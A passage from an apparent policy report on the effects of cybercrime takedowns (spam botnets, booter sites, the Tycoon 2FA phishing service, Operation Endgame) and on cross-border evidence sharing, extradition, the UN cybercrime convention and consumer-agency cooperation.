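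The effects also varied by country. Six weeks after the McColo takedown, spam was down in Belarus but up in Romania, Hungary and Russia. After the Bredolab takedown, spam nearly doubled in the Czech Republic while falling worldwide. One possible reason is displacement, the movement of offenders or customers to another service, place or method after enforcement. Operators who lose infected computers in one country may look for vulnerable ones in another. The study could not confirm this, but it fits the behavior of Cutwail's customers, who bought more machines when they lost some.

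### Why Rustock looked like a bigger success

Other accounts of the Rustock takedown were far more favourable. According to CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock*, the security company Commtouch estimated the world's spam at about 150 billion messages a day just before the takedown and 94 billion a day in early 2012, a fall of 37 per cent.

Rustock had sent about 30 billion messages a day. Even if other spammers had replaced none of them, its removal would account for only a little over half of the 56 billion that disappeared. Spam had also been falling since May 2010, so comparing message counts before and after the March 2011 takedown credits the takedown with a decline that was already under way.

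The choice of unit does not seem to explain the difference. Edwards and colleagues got essentially identical results when they repeated their analysis with messages per customer, even though a botnet of unusually busy machines accounts for a larger share of the world's messages than of its infected computers. The more important differences are that they looked at six weeks instead of a year and compared each week with a prediction based on the week before.

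The researchers conclude that measures such as better spam filters and stricter rules for card payments probably did more than the takedowns to reduce spam. Their regression fitted best when they divided the decade into three periods, with breaks in December 2010 and June 2012. They link the first break to the filters and the second to the payment rules. Email spam also declined partly because spammers changed methods. According to CircleID, they moved to smaller, more targeted campaigns and to fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter, so less spam did not necessarily mean less fraud.

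### Whether it helps to seize the machines

The takedowns of Bredolab and Rustock were followed by the largest lasting falls, and they were also the two in which the authorities physically seized the servers. Seizure might work better than cutting a connection because an operator who loses only the connection still has the machine and everything on it, and can reconnect it somewhere else.

But there are only two cases, and they had other things in common. Both takedowns happened within a few months of December 2010, when spam worldwide was beginning its long decline. The Bredolab operation also included an arrest, and the spam business Spamit.com had closed four weeks earlier, so the effects of the closure and the takedown are hard to separate. Authorities may also be more willing to collect hardware when they already know a lot about a botnet. Edwards and colleagues treat the link as a correlation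 that probably reflects such outside factors.

In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software to study three malware operations that the authorities targeted in late 2015. Activity by Dorkbot and Upatre fell sharply after takedowns that included seizures. Dridex, against which police used a sinkhole, grew throughout the takedown and kept growing until the end of February 2016.

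This evidence for physical seizure is weaker than it appears. Dorkbot's activity was already erratic before the seizure. The raid that preceded Upatre's fall targeted a different group, the makers of Dyre, a banking program that Upatre installed on victims' computers. Ife and colleagues could not explain why the raid should have affected Upatre's own distribution, which later moved from email services to a set of newly created Russian domains. The police may have redirected Dridex's command-and-control servers while the separate servers that spread the malware kept running. A fair test of physical seizure would need many similar botnets, some that lost their hardware and some that lost only their connections, and there are too few such cases on record.

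### The attack-for-hire seizures of 2018

Attack-for-hire sites provide better evidence because they are public, so researchers can see when each one disappears and returns. They sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions often cost $10 to $20 a month, and many buyers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Like sellers of phishing tools, the sites let people with little skill commit crimes that once required more.

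On 19 December 2018 the FBI announced that it had seized 15 domains belonging to booter sites, which sell denial-of-service attacks, and arrested three operators. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, measured the effect using decoy servers that look like badly configured machines. Attackers try to bounce traffic off these decoys, which reveals their targets. After adjusting for seasonal variation and the upward trend, the paper found that attacks were 32 per cent lower for ten weeks.

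*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same seizures using traffic data from a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and its results were less encouraging. Traffic to the servers that attackers use to bounce and amplify their attacks fell sharply, but neither the attack traffic reaching victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. One seized service was running on a new domain within three days, and its customers' old passwords still worked there.

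Collier and colleagues read this as a smaller reduction than their own, though the fall was temporary either way. They suggest that Kopp and colleagues may have found less because they modelled only about four months of data and ignored seasonal effects. Kopp and colleagues may also have found less because they counted only victims hit by more than one gigabit of traffic per second, which would leave out a fall in smaller attacks on home connections.

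The seizures had a longer-lasting effect on who sold the attacks. The FBI closed two of the three services that had dominated the market, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the attacks that the sites reported. In March 2019 one of the closed services came back under a similar name, and the total began to grow again.

The same study covers two other interventions. In October 2016 the owner of HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where attack sellers advertised, after a phone call with an FBI agent. Attacks fell 30 per cent for 13 weeks, longer than after any of the seizures, although arrests and other events around that time may have contributed. In April 2018 police in several countries took down the Webstresser service. Attacks fell 21 per cent worldwide for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands rose 146 per cent. The researchers believe customers were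 taking revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

Police tried again on a larger scale four years later. They seized 49 domains on 14 December 2022 and another 13 on 5 May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, worked with the police and had access to the traffic that still arrived at the seized domains. Their findings allow the four outcomes to be told apart:

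| Outcome | December 2022 (48 services) | May 2023 (11 services) |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | 25 services returned, after a median of 19 hours | All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours |
| Harm | Attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent, for at most about six weeks | No significant change |
| Customers | Replacement sites drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits | The newest replacement sites drew hardly any visits |
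| Operators | 23 services did not return | No service left |

A service that came back after one day was offline for only 0.7 per cent of the 142 days between the two waves, so downtime alone would have left it with more than 99 per cent of its business. But visits to the replacement sites were 80 to 90 per cent lower than visits to the old ones, a loss more than a hundred times as large. Visits are an imperfect measure of sales, since the most loyal customers may have been the ones who followed a service to its new address, but the gap is so large that losing customers clearly did far more damage than downtime.

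Customers had several reasons to stay away. The old address led to a police warning. A popular website that listed attack services had shut down, and sellers mostly announced their new addresses in Telegram channels that many customers did not follow. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had also set up fake attack-for-hire sites that let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. The fakes received only about 7,000 visits in two months, but once the agency had revealed them, customers could not be sure that a new site was genuine. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* describes this distrust as the main purpose of the fakes.

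But a customer who gives up on one site can still buy from another. A quarter of the visitors to the seized domains tried more than one of them. The two largest services, which accounted for over half of the attacks that sellers reported, survived both waves, and small new services appeared. This explains how the seized services could lose most of their visitors while the number of attacks recovered.

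Attacks fell, but only briefly. One network of decoy servers recorded a drop from about 45,000 attacks a week to 25,000, and the sellers' own counters fell from about 55 million to 45 million. Attacks of a type that these services use less often did not fall significantly. The police may not have caused all of the decline, because two of the four datasets also showed a significant dip at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore regard six weeks as an upper limit on how long the effect lasted. A 30 per cent reduction for all six weeks would have lowered the year's total by about 3.5 per cent.

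The second wave achieved so little partly because nine of its eleven targets had already rebuilt once and knew what to do. The median service took eight hours to get a newly bought domain working in the first wave and two hours in the second. The share of seized domains with American registrars also fell from 88 to 69 per cent, which suggests that some operators had begun to move out of reach, although the numbers are small. The first wave had also probably driven out the least committed operators.

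Of the 23 services that disappeared in December 2022, two openly gave up and the rest went quiet. In messages, operators called the income risky and unsustainable, offered a site's source code for sale and advertised for programming work. Operators giving up is the most lasting measured effect, though somebody who buys the source code can open a new site with it.

Takedowns may not drive away customers in every kind of fraud. Attack-for-hire sites and shops that rent out phishing tools have to be easy for strangers to find, but a crew that robs victims directly has no customers to lose. If its domain is down for one day in 142, that 0.7 per cent of lost time may be close to its whole loss, apart from having to send out new links.

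### Warning customers instead

The NCA had earlier tried a much cheaper approach. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for attack-for-hire services that such attacks were illegal.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, setting both at 100 in June 2016. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 while the advertisements ran, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attackers and victims tend to live in the same country, so this is what one would expect if the advertisements deterred British customers.

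Comparing the two countries is better than a simple before-and-after count, because anything that affected both should appear in both trends. But other events took place in Britain around the same time as the advertisements. A court sentenced a young man for his part in a large attack service on 19 December 2017, just before the advertisements began, and police arrested people in Britain over Webstresser in April 2018. British attacks started to grow again after August 2018, and later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

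Even if the whole effect was real, fraud would be harder to deter with advertisements. Many customers of attack-for-hire sites were young and believed they were acting legally, whereas someone who rents a fake bank login page already knows it is a crime.

### Takedowns since 2023

Most of the evidence on more recent takedowns is company telemetry, meaning counts of what a security company's products detect among its own customers. These companies sell protection against the services they count, and their customers are not a random sample of victims.

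Criminal operations have repeatedly returned after takedowns. Storm-1152, a Vietnamese group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, rebuilt its operation after Microsoft's first injunction. Lumma Stealer lost its domains in May 2025, but by July the security company Trend Micro was again seeing it target accounts at close to the usual rate. DanaBot, a program for stealing banking logins, stayed away longer. Police seized its servers in May 2025 and American prosecutors charged 16 people, but the security company Zscaler reported a new version in November. Six months is a long interruption for this trade, but we can't tell from it how many of DanaBot's customers used another program in the meantime.

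Tycoon 2FA, a phishing-as-a-service business that rented out ready-made phishing tools, is better documented. A victim who clicked on a link saw a copy of a Microsoft or Google login page. Tycoon passed whatever the victim typed, including any one-time code, to the real site and copied the session token that the site sent back. Because this token shows that somebody has already logged in, the thief could use it to enter the account without a password or a code. Tycoon's operators also used generative AI to produce harmless-looking decoy pages, which they showed to visitors outside the countries they were targeting.

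In mid-2025 the phishing service Tycoon was behind 62 per cent of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, according to CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*. On 4 March 2026, Europol announced that several companies and police in six countries had disrupted the service and seized 330 domains. These were the core of a much larger collection. On the same day, the non-profit Shadowserver sent national response teams 25,206 records of domains linked to Tycoon, according to its *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption*.

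Three companies then published measurements that seem to contradict one another. CrowdStrike saw Tycoon's activity drop to 25 per cent of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March and then return to normal. Barracuda, which filters email, found that Tycoon attacks had fallen by 77 per cent but still exceeded two million a month, according to ITPro's *Tycoon 2FA is down, but not out*. The login company Okta detected 885 attempts in the month before the takedown, 1,470 between the takedown and the end of March, and 631 in April, according to *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026).

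The companies counted different things. CrowdStrike's figures cover break-ins to its customers' cloud accounts, Barracuda's cover attacks that its email filters detected, and Okta's cover attempts on Microsoft customers who log in through Okta. Okta's figures are also later than CrowdStrike's, so Tycoon could have recovered in March, as CrowdStrike reported, and declined in April, as Okta's figures indicate.

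Okta's longer record, like the message counts for Rustock, can overstate the effect of a takedown if the comparison starts too early. Okta detected 29 per cent fewer attempts in April 2026 than in the month before the takedown. The fall from July 2025, when it detected 11,199 attempts, was 94 per cent, but nearly all of that came before the police acted.

Tycoon's customers could switch to rival services. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) reports more activity by the rivals Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy and by newcomers such as Sneaky 2FA, some of which had adopted Tycoon's techniques. SecurityWeek gives Barracuda's combined totals for Tycoon and three of its rivals as roughly 20 million attacks before the takedown and over 23 million afterwards. If these are monthly figures, like the two million for Tycoon, then Tycoon fell from about 9 million to 2 million while the other three rose from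 about 11 million to 21 million. On that reading, the takedown badly damaged Tycoon but did not reduce the total number of attacks across the four services.

Some of Tycoon's users also appear to have changed their method. Okta found strong similarities between old Tycoon campaigns and new ones that use device codes, the short codes people use to log in to a streaming service on their television. The thief starts a login, sends the victim the code and persuades them to enter it on the genuine website, which gives the thief access without a fake login page to copy the victim's password.

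The takedown also did not undo earlier thefts. Barracuda warns that stolen session tokens may have remained valid, and that copies of Tycoon's code on other people's servers were still running. CrowdStrike found that at least one of the addresses Tycoon used for break-ins had been active since January and remained active after the takedown. CrowdStrike considers takedowns much less effective when police cannot combine them with arrests or the seizure of physical assets. When it published its findings, nobody had reported any action against the people who ran Tycoon.

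## How police and prosecutors obtain evidence and arrests abroad

Before police can arrest the people behind a service like Tycoon 2FA, they have to identify them. Companies in other countries often hold the evidence, such as the payment record for a server or the IP addresses used to log in to an email account. Since enforcement jurisdiction ends at the border, prosecutors have to ask the other country for help. Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence or seizes property for another's criminal case. Handing over a suspect requires a separate procedure, extradition.

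### The path of a request

Suppose that a prosecutor in France has linked a fake bank login page to an email account at an American company and wants to read the messages in it. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014) describes the usual steps, based on replies from about forty states. The committee represents the members of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on computer crime. The French request would travel roughly like this:

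1. The prosecutor writes down the facts of the case, the offence and its penalty, the account and the dates of interest, and explains why the case needs the messages.
2. The French ministry of justice, acting as the central authority for such requests, checks the document, has it translated and sends it to the US Department of Justice.
3. The department's Office of International Affairs checks the request against American law and passes it to a prosecutor.
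4. The prosecutor asks a federal judge for an order. For the contents of messages, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime.
5. The company gives the messages to the American authorities, who compare them with what France asked for.
6. The messages return to the French prosecutor through the two central authorities.

If any of these officials find the request incomplete or too broad, they send it back for correction. Where no treaty applies, the request may also have to pass through the foreign ministries, as Japan requires. Translation adds delay and expense. In 2014, most states accepted requests in English, but Germany wanted them in German, Japan in Japanese and Slovakia in Slovak.

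The approval needed also depends on the kind of data. Subscriber information identifies the person behind an account, traffic data records when and where somebody connected from, and content is the messages themselves. German police could release subscriber information on their own authority but normally needed court approval for the other two. In Romania and the Philippines, a court had to approve all three. Investigators ask for subscriber information most often, and the committee found that the number of these simple requests slowed the whole system.

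### Grounds for refusal

Under the Budapest Convention, a state can refuse to help if it considers the offence political or believes that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or public order. It can also postpone help that would interfere with its own investigations. States told the committee that they also refuse when a suspect might face torture or the death penalty, or has already stood trial for the same offence. The United States may refuse requests that conflict with its protection of free speech.

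Fraud cases seldom raise any of these problems. A more serious problem is that some states refuse cases they consider minor or too much work, and they do not publish their thresholds. A case with one victim who lost a few hundred dollars counts as minor, even if the same ring has robbed thousands of people in several countries. A prosecutor who can show the whole pattern has a better chance of getting help, but may need foreign records to discover it. Armenia and Belgium described this as a vicious circle, in which other states would not cooperate without a formal request, but the request had to contain evidence that only those states could provide.

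Many states also require dual criminality, which means that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Article 25 of the Budapest Convention makes this easier to satisfy because the test applies to the conduct, whatever each country calls the offence. A request can still go ahead if French law calls a deception *escroquerie* and American law calls it wire fraud. The committee's report records that the United States applied the test infrequently, although the website PolicyRisk describes the American system as built on dual criminality.

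Since nearly every country punishes fraud, the requirement that conduct be a crime in both countries should rarely protect the people who take the money. It may protect their suppliers more, because renting out a voice-cloning program, for example, might be a crime in one country and lawful in another. A prosecutor can reduce that risk by describing how the supplier knowingly helped with the theft, instead of charging a special AI offence that the other country doesn't have.

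### Waiting times and disappearing evidence

The committee concluded in 2014 that a reply normally took between six and 24 months, and that investigators abandoned many cases as a result. These are estimates, since most states could not say how many requests for electronic evidence they handled. PolicyRisk gives a similar average of 12 to 24 months for the United States. In 2013 the US Department of Justice decided that its handling of foreign requests was a critical vulnerability to national security and needed reform, according to its inspector general's *Audit of the Criminal Division’s Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021).

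The delays persist. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, surveyed judges and prosecutors in all 27 member states about their work in 2024. According to Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents named slowness as one of their three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU, compared with 38 per cent for requests within the EU. The survey received only 63 detailed responses, so the large gap matters more than the exact percentages.

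Six months is a very long time for an online fraud. Half of the attack-for-hire services that returned after the police seizures of December 2022 were back within 19 hours. A hosting company may erase a rented server soon after the customer stops paying, and a customer's internet address may belong to somebody else a week later. Companies keep connection records for as long as they need them for billing or security, unless a law requires longer.

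There has been no EU-wide law requiring companies to store communications data since 2014, when the EU's highest court struck down the directive that did so. National rules vary. In April 2024 the court accepted that a state may make internet providers keep everyone's IP addresses to fight crime, provided they store them strictly apart from other personal data. The European Commission is considering new rules.

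In the same survey, 41 per cent of respondents had found that data held by a foreign company was already gone when they requested it. Another 43 per cent had made no such requests that year, so the share among those who had was about 72 per cent. A third of those who lost data this way said the loss had significantly affected the outcome of a case. They needed to ask sooner, or the company needed to keep its records longer, because a faster reply would not have recovered data that was gone before they asked.

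### Preserving data and sharing tips

Article 29 of the Budapest Convention lets one state ask another to make a company quickly preserve particular data before the formal request for it is ready. The company keeps the data for at least 60 days but does not hand it over. If the formal request arrives in that time, the company must keep the data until the other state decides on the request. Article 35 requires every member to run a contact point that investigators can reach at any hour. The convention had 82 members by May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

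This arrangement can keep data from disappearing, but it does not shorten the wait for it, and it has sometimes failed. Estonia told the committee that foreign data had vanished despite a preservation request, and Switzerland and Britain complained that they did not always receive confirmation. Some contact points could handle a formal request themselves, but the committee thought most played too small a part in the process.

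Police officers also share information informally, 10 to 50 times as often as their states use mutual legal assistance. Courts in many countries will not accept this information as evidence, but investigators can still use it to decide which company to approach or whom to watch. Article 26 of the convention lets a state pass on unrequested information. The receiving state can then open its own investigation and gather the evidence under its own law, which avoids much of the formal procedure.

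### Going straight to the company

Most investigators try to avoid going through governments and ask the company that holds the data. In a separate survey for the Europol and Eurojust report, 57 per cent of EU police officers said they used direct, voluntary requests most often, while 14 per cent named mutual legal assistance. Eight large online companies received 303,289 requests from EU authorities in 2024, about three and a half times as many as in 2018, and 76 per cent of the 2024 requests succeeded.

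The success rate comes from well-known companies with staff who deal with the police, and Google and Meta alone received 82 per cent of the requests. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how hosting companies that advertise to criminals would respond. Voluntary requests also work mainly for subscriber and traffic data, and each company sets its own rules. When officers chose up to five kinds of online service most relevant to their investigations, 8 per cent included AI platforms for 2024, compared with none the year before. If a fraudster used a hosted model, the AI company's account records might identify them even if they had hidden every other trace.

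Three newer legal arrangements would make direct access more dependable. The first two have limited membership, and the third applies only to companies that do business in Europe.

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would let investigators ask a foreign registrar who registered a domain and obtain subscriber information directly from a foreign company. Tracing a lookalike domain would no longer require a full government request, although a fraudster may have given the registrar a false name. The protocol also provides for rapid help in emergencies and for joint investigations. It needs five ratifications to take effect. According to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, 52 states had signed it by November 2026, but only four had ratified it, most recently Costa Rica in April. However, thirteen EU countries told Eurojust that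 their own laws already allowed similar orders for subscriber information.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the American government to sign agreements that let another country's investigators send their own legal orders directly to American companies. American investigators gain similar access to companies in the partner country. Without an agreement, US law generally prevents American companies from giving the contents of messages to a foreign government. Britain and Australia were the first two partners. A partner's orders must concern serious crime and may not target Americans or people in the United States. Its laws must also protect privacy and civil liberties, which rules out many of the countries where offshore fraudsters live. An agreement can help a partner identify fraudsters who use an American email service, but it does not help with arrests.

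The EU's electronic evidence rules apply from August 2026. They let an authority in one member state order a company in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, and to preserve data in the meantime. Companies that offer services in the EU must have an office or a legal representative there to receive the orders. The ten-day limit is about a twentieth of the shortest normal waiting time that the committee found in 2014. However, the rules do not require companies to store data before they receive an order. In late 2025, 40 per cent of police officers surveyed were not at all familiar with the rules. Companies worried that they could not predict how many orders they would receive.

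### Joint investigation teams

When several countries pursue the same group, their police and prosecutors can form a joint investigation team. The countries sign an agreement that names the members and states the investigation's purpose and duration. Each country then gathers evidence at home under its own law and shares it with the others without a new request for every document. A Dutch investigator who copies a server in the Netherlands can give the copy to a French colleague while the information is still useful.

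A joint investigation team can save time only after its members have negotiated an agreement to set it up, which takes effort. It is better suited to investigating a large criminal service with victims in several countries than a single theft. The Cybercrime Convention Committee noted that the Budapest Convention has no specific provision for such teams, so members have relied on other treaties. The Second Additional Protocol would add such a provision.

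### The United Nations convention

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is meant to extend this kind of cooperation to countries that never joined the Budapest Convention, including Russia and China. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

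The UN Cybercrime Convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. On 4 December 2026 it had three, and 96 signatories, according to Propp (2026) in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom had signed, but the United States had not. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* lists the three ratifying states as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Shortly after the signing ceremony in Hanoi, the Global Initiative, an organisation that studies organised crime, had expected the 40 ratifications fairly soon. At three a year they would take more than a decade, though the pace may well pick up as national parliaments complete their work.

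Supporters of the treaty argue that fraud gangs already work across borders and that police need a legal basis for following them. Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urge Indonesia to ratify the treaty it helped to write before criminal syndicates get ahead of the law. Many poorer countries also see the treaty as a way to get help with training and equipment. A country that wants to prosecute a fraudster who is in a state with which it has no other treaty would have an agreed procedure for requesting help.

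Critics object that the convention covers far more than cybercrime. States can use it to share electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes criticizing the government. Russia started the negotiations and, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026), had wanted the convention to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, warn of consequences for privacy, free expression and fair trials. They also point out that in January 2026 governments failed to agree on how far human rights groups and other outsiders may take part in the meetings that will oversee the convention.

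The convention allows a state to refuse a request if it has good reason to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. That should protect a dissident whose emails are stored in Canada, but it offers little protection when both governments want to silence the same person, because the government receiving the request has no reason to refuse.

On fraud alone, the supporters have the better argument. None of the first three members' reservations affects Article 13, which covers online fraud. Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, while Azerbaijan narrowed several of the computer offences. But the treaty would not give any ministry more translators or prosecutors. A request under it would follow much the same path as the French one above, and an unwilling government could still delay it.

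Some governments want to add new crimes to the convention through a supplementary protocol, and the UN is to discuss in January 2027 whether to negotiate one. China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Its draft would also hold advertising, technical support and payment companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, along with extremism and certain statements about history. The European Union wants evidence of a gap in the convention before any crimes are added, and Britain proposes first asking whether the convention or another treaty already covers the problem. The convention already covers AI-enabled fraud, because Article 13 applies to a deception whether a person or a program wrote the message. Anjum and Abdalla make a similar argument about crimes that involve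 new technology in general.

### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame is the largest current example of cooperation between police forces that trust one another. It targets the malware that criminals use to break into computers, which other criminals then exploit for fraud or extortion. From 15 to 19 June 2026, the participants disabled 326 servers and 142 domains, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). They targeted Amadey and StealC, which are also the targets of Microsoft's racketeering suit, and SocGholish, which infects computers through fake browser updates on hacked websites.

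| Participant | Part in the June 2026 action |
|---|---|
| Eurojust | Brought the authorities together beforehand and set up a channel for prosecutors to follow up |
| Europol | Passed on information in real time and cross-checked findings about suspects, servers and money |
| Germany | Federal police, Frankfurt's cybercrime prosecutors and the information security office took part |
| Netherlands | National prosecutors and police took part, and the high-tech crime unit supplied records of StealC's victims |
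| France | The Paris prosecutors' cybercrime unit and the national cybercrime police took part |
| Denmark | Prosecutors and police took part |
| Belgium | Helped to plan and carry out the takedown |
| United Kingdom, United States, Canada | The National Crime Agency, the FBI and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police took part |
| Microsoft and its partners | Dealt mainly with StealC's American domains, partly through civil court orders |
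| Shadowserver and the Registrar of Last Resort | Worked with police to seize and sinkhole StealC's other domains |

Eurojust does not break down the server count by country, so its figures don't show which country did the most. The police dealt with the domains that Microsoft's court order could not reach. Because the countries acted in the same week, the operators had less chance to move everything to a country where the paperwork was not yet complete.

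A week of seizures required a much longer period of preparation. Eurojust has helped the authorities exchange information and coordinate their actions since 2022, while *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) dates the operation itself from 2024. Mutual legal assistance remained slow, but the participants did much of the work before the operators knew about it. Investigators can do this when they are planning a raid, but not when a victim has just wired away their savings.

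The authorities also recovered 27 million stolen logins. Dutch police provided data on StealC thefts between July 2025 and June 2026, covering about 353,000 computer names in 231 countries and territories. Shadowserver used the data to notify national response teams and network owners so that people could change their passwords. Unlike sinkhole data, these records also identified accounts whose passwords StealC had already stolen.

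The participants flagged more than €41 million in cryptocurrency, which restricted its use but did not seize it. An exchange that sees the flag can refuse to turn the coins into ordinary money, but the owner may still control them, and no victim has got anything back. In an earlier phase of the operation, in May 2025, the authorities seized €3.5 million, which they might be able to return to victims.

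That phase also led to 20 international arrest warrants and put several suspects on the EU's most-wanted list. A warrant is a request to arrest someone, so it achieves nothing while the suspect stays in a country that ignores it. DanaBot, one of the programs police took down that month, was back by November. Shadowserver's list of the main results from June 2026 includes no arrests.

### Extradition or trial at home

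Once police know who an operator is and where they live, the victims' country can ask for extradition. Police where the suspect lives make the arrest, and a court checks the suspect's identity, the treaty and whether the conduct is a crime in both countries. Under Article 24 of the Budapest Convention, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison in both countries. In many countries a minister then makes the final decision, and the suspect can appeal along the way. Within the European Union, judicial authorities send a simpler arrest warrant directly to each other.

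Treaties don't guarantee extradition. Many states refuse to hand over their own citizens, and some need a treaty before they can hand over anyone. Azerbaijan has declared that it will accept the UN convention as a sufficient basis for extradition. Vietnam will do so only for states that do the same, and it says it must still implement the convention through its own laws.

The suspect's own country can hold the trial instead. If a member of the Budapest Convention refuses extradition solely because the suspect is its citizen, it must refer the case to its own prosecutors when the other country asks. The defendant doesn't have to be moved, and the court works in a language they understand. The victims' country, however, gives up control over the charges and the sentence, and it has to send its evidence abroad. If the evidence comes from several countries, the prosecutors may need several requests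 for mutual legal assistance.

The Fake ONNX case ended in such a trial. The group sold phishing kits that, like Tycoon, could get around a second login code. In November 2024, Microsoft and LF Projects, the part of the Linux Foundation that owns the real ONNX name, obtained a US court order and seized 240 of the group's domains. Microsoft reports that in February 2026, Egypt's Economic Court sentenced Abanoub Nady and other members of the group to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000. Egypt had signed the UN convention by then, but the convention was not in force, so the prosecution cannot have depended on it.

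The seizure took away the websites where the group sold its kits, which its members could have replaced within days. Prison makes rebuilding much harder for two or three years, and someone who can maintain the kits is harder to replace than a domain. Other sellers also learn that living outside the United States does not always keep them out of prison. The Egyptian case is not unique, since police made arrests in Nigeria within months of a similar seizure against the phishing service RaccoonO365.

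It is unknown how much phishing the sentences prevented. Customers who already had a kit could keep using it or rent another, as many of Tycoon's customers seem to have done. Earlier evidence on arrests is not encouraging. Spam did not fall after the Hermes-Carberp arrest in 2012, although that group stole banking logins. The Egyptian sentences also came 15 months after the seizure, which gave Fake ONNX's customers ample time to change suppliers.

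## How consumer and anti-spam agencies work together across borders

To convict the Fake ONNX group, Egyptian prosecutors needed suspects they could arrest and proof of their guilt. A consumer agency can often act with less because it sues in civil court, where it only has to show that its claims are more likely than not to be true. Under the American law against deceptive practices, the FTC does not have to prove that a seller meant to deceive anyone. It can ask a judge to freeze money or close a website while the case continues, even if no one has been arrested.

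Consumer agencies also collect complaints in bulk, which can show that many small losses belong to one large fraud. The FTC (2023) gives an early example in a report to Congress. In 2008, shoppers around the world complained that a site called Designer Brand Outlet had sent them counterfeit goods or nothing. The FTC spotted the pattern and alerted the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which contacted the Australian registrar that had sold the domain. The registrar quickly disabled the domain in late August, and in early September the Australian agency sued the operators, who were in China, and obtained an ex parte order freezing their assets. A court ruled against them in December.

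The case took less time than many states need to answer one request for criminal evidence, but it left the operators free in China, where they could open another shop. The FTC (2026) acknowledges in a report on cyberattacks that it cannot bring criminal charges or issue search and arrest warrants. When it finds a serious criminal, it has to persuade a prosecutor to take the case. The agency has had a unit for this since 2003 and says hundreds of fraudsters later faced criminal charges.

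### Three networks

A consumer-agency network is a standing arrangement through which consumer or anti-spam regulators share complaints, evidence and investigative help. Two networks and a shared complaints website matter most for offshore fraud:

| Arrangement | Origin | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN) | 1992, with the FTC among the founders | Consumer protection authorities from dozens of countries | Exchange information about frauds and coordinate campaigns |
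| econsumer.gov | 2001, as an ICPEN project | Consumer agencies that have joined the project | Collect complaints about foreign sellers, now in nine languages, and share them |
| Unsolicited Communications Enforcement Network (UCENet) | 2004, as the London Action Plan; renamed in 2016 | Anti-spam, telecommunications and consumer regulators, along with some companies | Exchange information about spam, phishing and unwanted calls and texts |

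The London Action Plan began at a London meeting called by the FTC and Britain's Office of Fair Trading. Its members agreed to name contact points and hold regular calls, so that an investigator in Canada would know whom to contact in South Korea. Like ICPEN, it has no investigators or courts of its own and cannot order a member to take a case. An official in South Korea can hand over a company's records only if Korean law allows it.

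Some members have gone further and signed memoranda of understanding, which are written promises to try to help one another. The FTC has signed one with public authorities in UCENet and others with individual agencies in countries including Canada, Mexico, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. It notes that many foreign agencies cannot assist it without such an agreement. But these agreements are of little use to an agency whose own law forbids it to share its files, as US law forbade the FTC until 2006.

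### What the SAFE WEB Act allows

Congress passed the US SAFE WEB Act in December 2006, giving the FTC several powers it had requested the year before. The name stands for "Undertaking Spam, Spyware, And Fraud Enforcement with Enforcers beyond Borders".

The first allows the FTC to give a foreign agency confidential material that it obtained by compulsion, if the agency promises to keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. Previously the FTC could share such material only with other American enforcers. The conduct under investigation must be fraudulent or deceptive, or substantially similar to something the FTC's own laws prohibit. This test resembles the dual criminality requirement but is looser, and it allows the FTC to help foreign police as well as civil regulators. By June 2023, the FTC had answered 175 requests from 43 agencies in 20 countries.

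Sharing information can also help the FTC's own cases. In *First Consumers*, a 2014 case, callers in Canada posed as government and bank officials to get older Americans' account details, then used those details to draw cheques on the victims' accounts. The FTC gave information to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who helped deliver the court papers to the Canadian defendants. The court banned the ringleader from telemarketing and entered a judgment of $10.7 million.

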